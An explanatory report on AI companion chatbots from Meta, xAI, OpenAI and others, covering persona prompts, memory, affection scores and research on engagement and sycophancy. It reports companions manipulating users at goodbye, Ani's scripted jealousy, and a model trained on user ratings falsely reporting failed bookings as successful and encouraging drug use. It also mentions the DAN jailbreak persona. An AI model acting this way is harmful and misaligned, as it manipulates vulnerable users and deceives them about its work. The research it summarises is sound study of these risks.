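# AI companion chatbots from large technology companies: commercial incentives and user wellbeing

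## What AI companions are and which large companies offer them

An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to as they would to a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. Most of the conversation is by text on a phone, though some companions also have a synthetic voice and an animated figure. Small firms such as Replika and Character.AI made the idea widely known. Since 2023 several of the largest technology companies have added such chatbots to services that already reach hundreds of millions of people. Many users also look for company in chatbots officially meant for other purposes, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

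The US consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, which considers AI companions unsafe, limits the term in its report *Counterfeit Companionship* to applications "whose primary use is engagement in human-like interaction". On that basis, a companion product is a chatbot that its maker sells or presents mainly as someone to have a relationship with. A general assistant is sold for many tasks, such as drafting letters or fixing code, though some people treat it as a companion.

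The line between AI companions and general assistants depends more on marketing and use than on technology, and one app can be both. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers factual questions in one mode and presents an animated girlfriend in another. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, focused on use when it opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how chatbots affect children and teenagers who use them as companions. According to AP News' *FTC launches inquiry into AI chatbots acting as companions* (2025), the agency wrote to Character.AI's parent company, whose whole business was companionship, and to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI and xAI.

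### Language model, persona, system prompt and memory

Nearly every current AI companion uses a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Further training makes the replies useful and polite. The resulting model can imitate many characters, and the company has to choose which one the user will meet.

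That character, or persona, is the name, personality, backstory and manner that a company or user gives a chatbot. It is usually set out in the system prompt, a page or more of instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's messages. They can cover tone, forbidden subjects, how affectionate to be and what to do if the user mentions self-harm. Users do not normally see these instructions.

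A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The app around it provides memory by storing facts from earlier conversations and adding them to the model's input later. Suppose a woman mentions on Monday that she is dreading a job interview, and the app saves a short note. When she returns on Thursday and types a greeting, the app combines the system prompt, the note and her greeting into one text for the model to continue. The model is likely to respond by asking how the interview went, and to her it looks as if a friend had been thinking of her.

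All of these parts are easy to change. A company can turn a general assistant into a companion by giving it a new system prompt, a voice and a drawing, and it can change an existing companion's character for every user overnight.

### From ELIZA to Ani

People confided in chatbots long before language models existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published ELIZA, a program that searched the user's sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn it into a question. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If a user mentioned their mother, it would ask to hear more about their family, though it had no stored knowledge of any subject. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. The episode troubled him, and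 he spent much of his later career warning against entrusting human matters to computers.

Microsoft's software centre in Asia released the first companion from a large technology company, Xiaoice, in China in 2014. Xiaoice had the persona of a young woman and was designed to recognise the user's mood. It spread to more than 40 platforms in four countries, and its makers put its reach at 660 million online users by 2022, though that figure gives little indication of how many people talked to it regularly. Microsoft had spun off the business as a separate company in July 2020. That company's main app has since closed, and most of the founding team has left.

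Replika, which the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda launched in 2017, grew out of a chatbot she made from the messages of a friend who had died. It gives each user one companion that the user names and shapes. According to a Harvard case study that Public Citizen cites, the company's internal research found that its heaviest users tended to be people in difficulty. Some had bipolar disorder or a terminal illness, and others had gone through a divorce or lost a job. The company considered becoming a mental health service but decided against it, partly because of the risk of attracting people in crisis.

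Character.AI, launched in 2022, lets users write personas and publish them for others, so the app offers millions of characters, many of them borrowed from fiction. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on conversational models at Google and left to build their own product. In August 2024 Google hired both back, along with part of their research team, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language-model technology. The press reported a price of about $2.7 billion. Google did not buy the company, which formally stayed independent and kept running the app under its own name. Families who later sued Character.AI over their children's deaths also named Google as a defendant.

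Large platforms also began to build their own AI companions. Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat in February 2023, first for subscribers and two months later for everyone. It placed the chatbot at the top of the list where users find their friends. Meta introduced a set of AI characters in September 2023, some with the faces of celebrities, and dropped the celebrity versions within a year. It replaced them with AI Studio, a tool that lets users create characters for themselves or others. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that AI friends could meet a need among people who have fewer friends than they would like.

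xAI went furthest in presenting a companion as a lover. In July 2025, as Desmarais (2025), in *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend*, reported, it announced two companions for premium users of Grok. One was Ani, a figure in the style of Japanese animation that responded to sexually explicit commands. The other was a red panda with two temperaments: Rudi, who tells bedtime stories, and Bad Rudi, who swears at the user. The paywall seems to have been short-lived or partial, since Tom’s Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* describes the feature as free in the iPhone app. Its reviewer, who found the experience uncomfortable, thought that the moving figure, the emotional voice and the grasp of conversational cues put it well ahead of older products of the kind.

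### What the large companies offer now

Only some large technology companies sell companion products. They change or withdraw these features quickly, often for only some users, so each entry below has a date.

| Company | Companion product | General assistant that people also use for company | Most recent known change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | AI characters on Facebook and Instagram, including those that users make in AI Studio | Meta AI | Announced a pause in teenagers' access to characters, January 2026 |
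| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Companions in the Grok app, including Ani and Rudi | Grok | Android version reported, March 2026 |
| OpenAI | None | ChatGPT, with a choice of personalities | Retired GPT-4o, a model to which many users were attached, February 2026 |
| Google | None under its own name; licensed Character.AI's technology | Gemini, with custom versions called Gems | Character.AI deal, August 2024 |
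| Microsoft | None since it spun off Xiaoice | Copilot | Added Mico, an optional animated face, October 2025 |
| Amazon | None | Alexa+, a voice assistant | Announced Alexa+, February 2025 |
| Snap | My AI, which also answers general questions | My AI | Opened to all users, April 2023 |
| ByteDance | Maoxiang, a character app in China | Doubao | Maoxiang launched, 2024 |

xAI's position has changed most. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it on 2 February 2026 and so took on the companions along with the chatbot. They were still part of the product that spring: *SpaceX Warns That Grok’s NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026), a news report on the company's filing for a stock market listing, mentions Ani among xAI's companions and adds that SpaceX warned investors about the FTC inquiry. A small review site, in *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), counted five characters and dated their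 arrival on Android phones to March 2026. That is thin evidence for the details, and it does not settle what Grok offered at the end of the year.

The same company's newest product, Grok Bot, is for work. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes software agents that stay active between conversations and can begin a task without a prompt. The example agents have human first names and report on inboxes, receipts and flat-hunting. The designers say a central question was "how the interface should shape the relationship between user and agent". None of this makes Grok Bot a companion product, but a name, a lasting presence and unprompted messages also make a companion feel like a person. General assistants are acquiring these features for reasons unrelated to loneliness.

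General assistants from OpenAI and Google can take on a persona without becoming companion products. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers for some months. Public Citizen notes that by late 2025 ChatGPT offered ready-made personalities such as "Friendly" and "Quirky". Google promotes its Gems as custom experts, such as a career coach or a coding helper. A Gem is in effect a set of standing instructions that the user writes, and a user can as easily describe a friend. Microsoft has advertised Copilot as an "everyday AI companion" while selling it mainly as a helper for work and search.

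### How many people use them

Published user figures measure different things. In its filing, SpaceX reported about 550 million monthly users of X and Grok combined as of 31 March 2026, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. That second number was about 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*. The 117 million includes people who once asked Grok to explain a post on X as well as people who talk to Ani every night, so it can serve as a very high upper limit on the number of Grok companion users at that date.

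Downloads of Grok, however, had fallen by more than half from a January peak of 20 million, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report from May cited in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). Active use can grow while downloads fall, because people can use Grok inside X without downloading the separate app, and because a download is counted once while an active user is counted again each month.

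ChatGPT has far more users than Grok. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* compares OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million users a week with Grok's 117 million a month. The real gap is wider, since a monthly count for ChatGPT would include many people whom the weekly count leaves out.

Character.AI, a dedicated companion product, at one time claimed 20 million monthly users. People used it unusually heavily, for up to 93 minutes a day on average, according to Public Citizen's report. The same report cites the market research firm Appfigures, which counted 337 companion apps with revenue worldwide in 2025 and 118 million downloads in 2024. About two-thirds of the users in the Appfigures data were men, and 65% were aged 18 to 24. The data exclude anyone under 18, although companion use is common among teenagers, according to surveys.

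The best public evidence on how adults use general assistants comes from the companies that make them. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and academic economists applied an automated classifier to about 1.1 million conversations. It put 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role-play. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that people began 2.9% of conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, out of an emotional or psychological need. Most of these were requests for advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

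Both companies have an interest in low numbers, and both methods could miss some companionship. If a man who regards ChatGPT as his partner asks it for a recipe, for example, the message would count as cooking. The methods could also overcount, since a question about how to apologise to one's sister belongs under relationships but may involve no attachment to the chatbot.

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), an older analysis led by researchers at MIT, gives a very different picture. It examined a million logs of ChatGPT conversations and ranked sexual content as the second most common use. But those logs came from people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access through a public research site. The site required no account, so it probably drew a disproportionate number of people who didn't want sexual requests linked to their own accounts. OpenAI's sample is the better guide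 to ordinary use.

ChatGPT users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection comes to some 340 million a week, and the 0.4% involving games and role-play to about 72 million. The number of people sending these messages is harder to estimate, because a few heavy users may account for much of the total, or many people may each send a few.

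In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.15% of users active in a given week sent such messages. The share of users is five times the share of messages because one such message is enough to count a user, while that user's messages about other things, such as homework or tax returns, lower the share of messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people.

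That estimate covers signs of strong attachment, a narrower category than using a chatbot for company. The number of people who use one for company is unknown, but a small fraction of ChatGPT's users would be enough to rival the dedicated apps. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, and 2.2% of them would equal the 20 million users Character.AI claimed in a month.

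## How companions are designed to form a bond

People treat computers as social beings even when they know they are machines. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to research older than language models, which showed that people unintentionally apply the manners of human conversation to machines. The paper also reports interviews with 30 members of a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with a chatbot. The relationship felt real to them even though they knew their partner was software.

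Companion products build on this response with features that encourage users to attribute a mind to the software, confide in it and feel heard by it. Over time, some users come to rely on it for comfort as they would on a parent or partner, a bond that psychologists call attachment. xAI's Ani has nearly all of these features. Its instructions became public, so outsiders know more about how it works than they do about most companions from large companies.

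### The persona

Grok's website at one point exposed the system prompts for many of its personas, including a therapist, a conspiracy theorist and Ani, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The conspiracy theorist's prompt includes the instruction "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate". A blogger's copy, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, gives what appears to be Ani's full prompt. The copy is probably genuine, because MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, a trade-press article from launch week, quotes several of the same phrases.

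The prompt begins with a biography of Ani, who is 22, grew up in a tiny town with a dog called Dominus, dresses in black and is secretly a bit of a nerd. Ani likes indie music and quiet nights, dislikes arrogance, and gives small animals mythological names. The prompt later instructs the model to play the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a "commited, codepedent relationship" (spelling as in the original). The model should be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", shout expletives when jealous and expect the user's undivided adoration. People normally use "codependent" as a warning about couples who need each other so much that neither partner can manage alone.

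Other lines in the prompt keep the model from sounding like software. It should talk like a loving girlfriend rather than an assistant, and it should avoid asking whether the user is comfortable with a subject, because this "feels unnatural". Dropping that question makes the conversation smoother, but it also removes a check on consent in a prompt that instructs the model to be sexually explicit and to "initiate most of the time".

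A few hundred words like these take little effort to write, and they make it much easier to attribute a mind to the program. A user who asks about Ani's childhood hears about her dog, Dominus, and hears about the same dog a week later. Jealousy is even more persuasive, because it implies that the speaker has something to lose. The prompt describes Ani and the user as having just met in one line and as a committed couple in another, possibly because xAI added instructions over time without removing the old ones.

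The prompt also includes an instruction to share stories, plans and opinions from Ani's life, but only when they relate to what the user has just said. People tend to share personal things when someone else does, so a character that talks about itself encourages the user to do the same. Pang and colleagues cite studies in which people disclosed more to a chatbot because it was always available and didn't judge them.

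Some evidence suggests that people confide in Meta's chatbots. Fortune (2025), summarising a Business Insider report, said four contract workers who reviewed conversations with the chatbots had seen users share their real names, phone numbers and email addresses along with highly personal details. The workers also said they saw unredacted personal data more often than on similar projects for other companies. Four accounts are too few to show how common this is, and they don't distinguish Meta's companion characters from its general assistant.

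xAI wrote Ani's character, but many smaller companies let users create their own. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examined five of the most popular relationship apps on Android phones: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. None belongs to a large technology company. Depending on the app, users could set a character's looks, age, voice and backstory, and some apps let them write its thoughts. Users can therefore describe an ideal partner and then talk to it, which speeds up attachment, according to the research Pang and colleagues review.

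Users of general assistants do some of this design work themselves, without help from the company. In early 2024, a woman known as Lisa documented her relationship with "DAN" on the Chinese platform RedNote, in posts that drew more than ten million views. DAN is a persona that ChatGPT adopts when a user pastes in a prompt written to get around its restrictions. Members of the community around such relationships share prompt guides and compare persona settings.

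### Memory and constant availability

A companion's persona is the same for everyone until it starts to remember things about a particular user. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who use an AI boyfriend on the social platform Soul, draws on earlier research to explain what sustains such a bond. It helps if the companion retains past conversations, remembers how the user phrases things and recognises the routines they like. Some users whose companions lost their history compared the loss to a lobotomy.

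Some products also use memory to suggest that the companion has a life between conversations. Replika's character keeps a diary, which Rauh and colleagues think reinforces the illusion that it stays active while the app is closed. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports that the companion on a smaller app, Nika AI, writes a journal entry about its feelings once a conversation has passed fifty exchanges. Grok's companions have told testers that they think about the user when the user is away. The model runs only when the app sends it text, so it does not think about the user in between.

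Remembered details and attentive replies help users feel heard, meaning that they feel attended to and understood. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas (2026) of Harvard Business School reviews experiments in which this feeling explained why talking to a companion briefly relieved loneliness. Psychologists had usually thought that only other people could make someone feel heard.

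To study how companions create closeness, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with one when they were 18 to 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions adapted very closely to the user's point of view and themselves raised the emotional intensity of the relationship. Agreeing with someone is an easy way to make them feel understood, which is one reason sycophancy is hard to separate from warmth. The study doesn't show how common these behaviours are, because it is small and recruited partly among people who had posted publicly about their relationships.

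A companion is also available at any hour. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a product review by a US organisation that rates technology for families, reports that one of Grok's companions agreed at once when a tester asked it to talk "all night". A human friend would eventually need to sleep, and the user would have to go to bed, wait until morning or call someone else. In an interview study of 14 Replika users that De Freitas cites, people talked to the app every day, for anything from minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked, and others routinely used it at lunch or before bed.

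### Voice and a moving body

Much of Ani's prompt concerns speech. Replies should be short, sometimes only a sentence or two, as if Ani were reacting on the spot. The model must write numbers as words and never write "soft giggle", presumably because the synthetic voice would read the phrase aloud. Ani can also make a heartbeat sound, spin, dance, come closer to the screen and undress, and the animated face shows shyness, sadness or frustration.

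With text alone, users have to imagine a companion's emotional signals. A voice and a face supply them directly, and people are used to reading feelings from both. According to Public Citizen, an early version of xAI's Ani opened by asking the user to sit down and relax, then said, "Ani is going to take care of you." In plain text, the same words would read like advertising copy. But a figure that looks almost human can cause unease, an effect known as the uncanny valley, and researchers disagree about how much human likeness helps. Ani's cartoon style may avoid some of this problem.

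Musk personally oversaw Ani's creation, according to Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), a Russian summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. To make Ani realistic, xAI required employees to provide recordings of their faces and voices as training material and to sign away the rights to them indefinitely. Some employees worried about how the company would use the recordings, but xAI treated participation as part of the job.

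### Affection levels

Grok scores the user's relationship with its companion. The best account comes from Common Sense Media, whose testers used the app between November 2025 and January 2026. Users raise their relationship level by spending time talking to the companion and by doing things it "likes". Coming back regularly maintains a "streak", which unlocks new clothing for the character. Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*, a hobbyist's guide from 2025, says users can ask for lingerie once they reach level 5, but it does not explain how this was established.

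The app seems to handle the score partly outside the prompt. MediaPost reported that Ani became sexually explicit after a certain level of engagement, yet the blogger's copy of the instructions has no such condition and calls for explicit talk from the start. The copy does have slots for the app to fill in, such as the time of day, what Ani is wearing and whether music is playing. The blogger also posted a Chinese version that differs in one line. The English line calls for a happy, curious voice because Ani is intrigued by the user, while the Chinese line calls for a soft, relaxed one because the user is beginning to notice Ani. The app may swap in lines like these as the level rises, but two copies of one prompt are weak evidence.

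The score turns affection into visible progress for the user. Ordinary courtship also rewards attention, but it has no displayed score that resets after one missed evening. Common Sense Media traces these mechanics to social media, mobile games and online gambling. They are also common among smaller companies. Rauh and colleagues found levels and other game features in several of the five apps they studied, and Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games. Nomi had no levels, games or shop, so a product can offer a simulated relationship without them.

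Researchers do not know how much the levels add to the bond. Common Sense Media concluded that they create dependency, but it tested the product and did not follow users over time. Rauh and colleagues also examined screens and menus rather than following users. To isolate the effect, a company would have to run an A/B test of the same character with and without a score. xAI could easily run one, but there is no public record of such a test.

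Public evidence of how Ani has changed since launch is limited. Tech Dev Notes describes a character who "secretly desires" to be the user's girlfriend and flirts "subtly", which is milder than the original wording and may reflect a revision by xAI. But the same guide calls Ani extremely jealous, so it is weak evidence that her character has changed. In the winter of 2025–26, Common Sense Media's testers still encountered possessive companions that presented themselves as more understanding and trustworthy than the user's real friends. It is unclear whether xAI has changed the instructions or the scoring since January 2026.

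### Messages that the chatbot sends first

In July 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was training chatbots to message users without being prompted, in a project known internally as Omni. The report drew on documents from Alignerr, a company that supplies Meta with people to label and review training data. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* explained that the project covered the characters people make in AI Studio. The Decoder, citing the same documents, reported that the purpose was to raise engagement.

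Under the rules, a character could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages in the previous 14 days. It could send one follow-up, and had to stop if the user did not answer. The message was supposed to fit the character and draw on earlier conversations. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes an example in which a character that had helped a user find music hoped the user had had "a pleasant day" and asked about new favourite soundtracks. Meta confirmed the work, according to the same article.

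When a person messages you unexpectedly, it suggests they have been thinking of you, and ignoring the message seems rude. A notification from a character the user already knows can prompt the same feelings. Meta's limit on follow-ups reduces the pressure to reply, because a user who doesn't answer receives no more messages. The five-message threshold is easy to meet, since one short chat is enough. It is unclear whether a reply allows the character to write again a week later. The reports describe a test in 2025, so they don't establish how many people received such messages or which rules Meta uses now.

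Other companies have sent more insistent messages. Common Sense Media found that Grok's companions used push notifications to invite users back, sometimes to continue a sexual scene. Public Citizen describes apps that tell users who have become less active that the companion is lonely and misses them, whereas Meta's reported rule would bar messages to anyone who had been silent for two weeks. On Linky, users received unprompted messages from strangers and could not easily tell whether the senders were people or AI characters.

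### Replies to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close the app, though they don't have to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of real chats, and in more than half of the longest ones. When a user says goodbye, the company can tell that they are about to leave, and the chatbot can still reply.

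The researchers tested how six companion apps (PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish) respond when a user says goodbye. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty or hinted at a secret, and others described the character physically holding the user back.

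The widely quoted figure of 37.4% manipulative replies is the average for five of the apps: PolyBuzz (59%), Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish, a wellness app whose maker is legally a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative replies. Across all 1,200 replies, including Flourish's, the figure is about 31%.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the tactics work. About 1,160 US adults talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie, which the researchers had built on an OpenAI model. Each participant then had to send a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the average results of both experiments.

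| Reply to the goodbye | What the chatbot wrote | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook | It wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | It grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | It complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
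| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply. The paper's headline increase of "up to 14×" is closest to the rise in messages after the curiosity hook; time spent rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. Curiosity explained the hook's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics, as people told the chatbot off. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and more than four in ten were polite about it.

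For a company, the curiosity hook is the most attractive of these tactics. It kept people on the app longest and made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral farewell did, although they recognised it as manipulative when asked. Guilt and restraint made people much more likely to want to quit. In a third experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on much of a relationship.

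The participants in these experiments were paid to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot, and the experimenters told them when to say goodbye. The experiments therefore show that the wording of a reply can delay an exit by a minute or so, but not that it changes how much people use a companion over months. The audit of the six apps measured what the companions wrote, so it cannot show whether anyone at the companies intended it. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, for example, and a language model trained on romantic fiction may write like a possessive lover without instructions to keep anyone online. Flourish's result suggests, however, that a company can avoid such replies if it wants to.

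None of the six apps belongs to Meta, OpenAI or xAI, and the researchers deliberately left out general assistants such as ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to those companies. Even among the five apps with manipulative replies, the rate varied more than fourfold, which makes an average from small companies a poor guide to a large one. Ani's instructions to act jealous and the possessiveness that Common Sense Media recorded make similar replies likely on Grok, but they don't provide a measured rate. Measuring the rate for Meta's characters and ChatGPT would require repeating the test.

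### Companions as attachment targets

Attachment theory first described the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adult partners, pets and even objects. It predicts that people under stress will seek out a figure who seems reliable and protective. De Freitas argues that attachment theory is the right way to understand companions, and that they attract unusually strong attachment. He calls them "hyper attachment objects".

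De Freitas bases his argument on a comparison of companions with other sources of attachment. A pet responds and doesn't judge, but it can't appear to understand what happened at work. A celebrity seems to have an inner life but doesn't answer, and a treasured object is always there but does nothing. Friends and partners can understand and reassure, but they also judge and are sometimes busy. A companion appears to combine the strengths of all of these: it responds, empathises, validates, never judges, seems to have feelings and is available at any hour. It can also appear to need care. De Freitas rated the features himself, based on typical cases, so the comparison explains his hypothesis but doesn't test it.

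Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: people stay close to the figure, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it to go out into the world. For closeness, De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. For separation, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, but less than the loss of a pet. The evidence for comfort is mostly limited to short-term relief from loneliness.

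Of the signs of attachment, a secure base, meaning the confidence to go out into the world, has the weakest support, as De Freitas acknowledges. In one six-week study, students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students who had no app. But other studies raise the concern that time with a companion replaces time with people. A companion that doesn't provide a secure base may comfort people but do little to help them live apart from it.

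The word "hyper" also overstates the survey results. Companions outrank other technologies, but Replika users ranked family members first for closeness and pets first for mourning. The sample also consisted of people who had kept using the app, so it would miss those who tried it and felt nothing. The ChatGPT ranking matters more for the large companies because it suggests that a general assistant does not ordinarily become an attachment figure, even if it does for some users.

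People also have a separate impulse to protect anyone who appears distressed, and De Freitas's most original claim is that a companion can trigger it by simulating distress. Leaving then means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help. Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that asked for care and begged for love, and one that threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

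The farewell experiments offer little support for this mechanism so far. The message that appealed most directly to the user's care, "I exist solely for you", produced the smallest increase in time and messages. Guilt did not explain any tactic's effect. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this after a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, because people mostly feel guilt towards those they are already close to. The theory could still hold for long relationships, which these experiments did not examine.

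De Freitas makes two predictions that would test it. First, if researchers strengthen a user's attachment, for instance through repeated personal conversations, appeals for care should then delay that user's exit more than a stranger's. Second, where companions replace human company, the users who withdraw from other people should be those who feel responsible for the companion, even after accounting for how much comfort they seek from it. Testing the second prediction requires long-term studies that measure responsibility and comfort-seeking separately.

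## How training on user approval produces flattery

Ani acts devoted because its prompt tells the model to play a girlfriend who is madly in love. But training can also lead a chatbot to flatter users without any such instruction. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. It occurs in general assistants as well as companion products, and the best-documented case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

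### From ratings to a reward signal

After its first round of training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it isn't reliably helpful. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly writes replies to prompts, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

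The score, called the reward signal, usually combines several signals. OpenAI lists whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for the model's behaviour, and whether users like it. People can't rate every reply a model writes in training, so developers often train a second program, a reward model, to predict their ratings. It learns from many human judgements, such as which of two replies is better, and can then score replies that nobody has read.

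Suppose a user shares a short story and asks for an opinion. The model could point out that the ending doesn't work, or it could call the story deeply moving. If people have tended to reward praise with a thumbs-up, praise will score higher and training will make it more common, even if nobody at the company wants this.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes two other ways ratings can mislead. People rate a reply immediately, though any harm from it may appear much later, and they often can't tell whether the chatbot has told them the truth. Companies still have a reason to use these ratings, because users provide them for free, while professional raters cost money.

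An invented example shows how much the weight on approval matters. Suppose that a candid reply to the short story scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If approval has weight *w* and quality has the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

- Candid reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
- Flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

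The totals are equal when 0.6*w* = 0.2, which makes *w* one third. Above that, the flattering reply scores higher, even if quality still counts for almost twice as much as approval. At a weight of 0.30, the candid reply scores 0.71 and the flattering reply 0.69. At 0.35, the scores are 0.695 and 0.705. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply training encourages. Real training involves more signals and a wide variety of prompts, so such a change would lead to flattery in some conversations before others.

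### Choosing between finished versions

Users' behaviour can shape a chatbot even if it is never part of the reward signal. A company can train several versions of a model and compare the best ones in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. The company then measures how each group behaves, including how many people return the next day, and releases the version that does best. If one version happens to flatter more, and flattered users return more often, the company will pick that version even though it didn't train any model to bring people back.

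So a company can truthfully say it doesn't train its models on engagement and still release a model it chose for engagement. The test also doesn't measure why people returned. One person may come back because the chatbot fixed a spreadsheet and another because it called them brilliant, and the test counts both visits the same.

This kind of selection is cruder than training because a company compares only a handful of candidates. But it comes near the end of the process, when a good result can outweigh earlier doubts.

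### Earlier chatbots built for long conversations

Makers of companion chatbots were explicitly optimising for engagement years before ChatGPT existed. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft optimised XiaoIce for the expected number of conversation turns per session. The average was 23, which the paper reports was higher than in conversations with other chatbots or between people.

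The team knew that a chatbot could inflate this number. A bland reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" may prolong a chat, but few people want to return to a chatbot that keeps saying it. The team therefore averaged it over millions of users and typically one to six months, and also counted active users. This is a sensible guard against boring replies, but it offers little protection against enjoyable replies that are bad for people, because those could also raise the long-run average.

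Aiming for long conversations is also different from aiming for frequent visits. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of another Microsoft chatbot, Zo, found that users with very long sessions had fewer sessions, while the most frequent visitors had shorter ones. The data are correlational, so they don't show that long chats make people return less often.

Chai Research, whose app was one of the six in the farewell audit, used engagement more directly. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on users' behavior. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. The chatbot drafted several replies at each turn, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. In A/B tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than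 30%.

The company got these results by choosing among the chatbot's drafts, without retraining the chatbot itself. The paper reads like an unfinished company report and still contains editing notes, but its retention tests had at least 10,000 new users in each group. Better storytelling may have lengthened the chats as much as flattery did. Chai later did comparatively well in the farewell audit, so a company's pursuit of longer chats doesn't reliably predict which tactics its chatbot will use.

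### Training on the approval of a susceptible minority

Williams and colleagues tested the effect of training a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users. In one setting, users in a therapy-style chat wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. In another, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system failed.

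Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded. Both kinds of reply got better ratings than honest ones.

Not every user rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else. In the invented example above, a single weight determines whether the model is candid or flattering with all users, but a model that can tell users apart can give each one whichever response they reward. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot's memory could allow the same kind of targeting.

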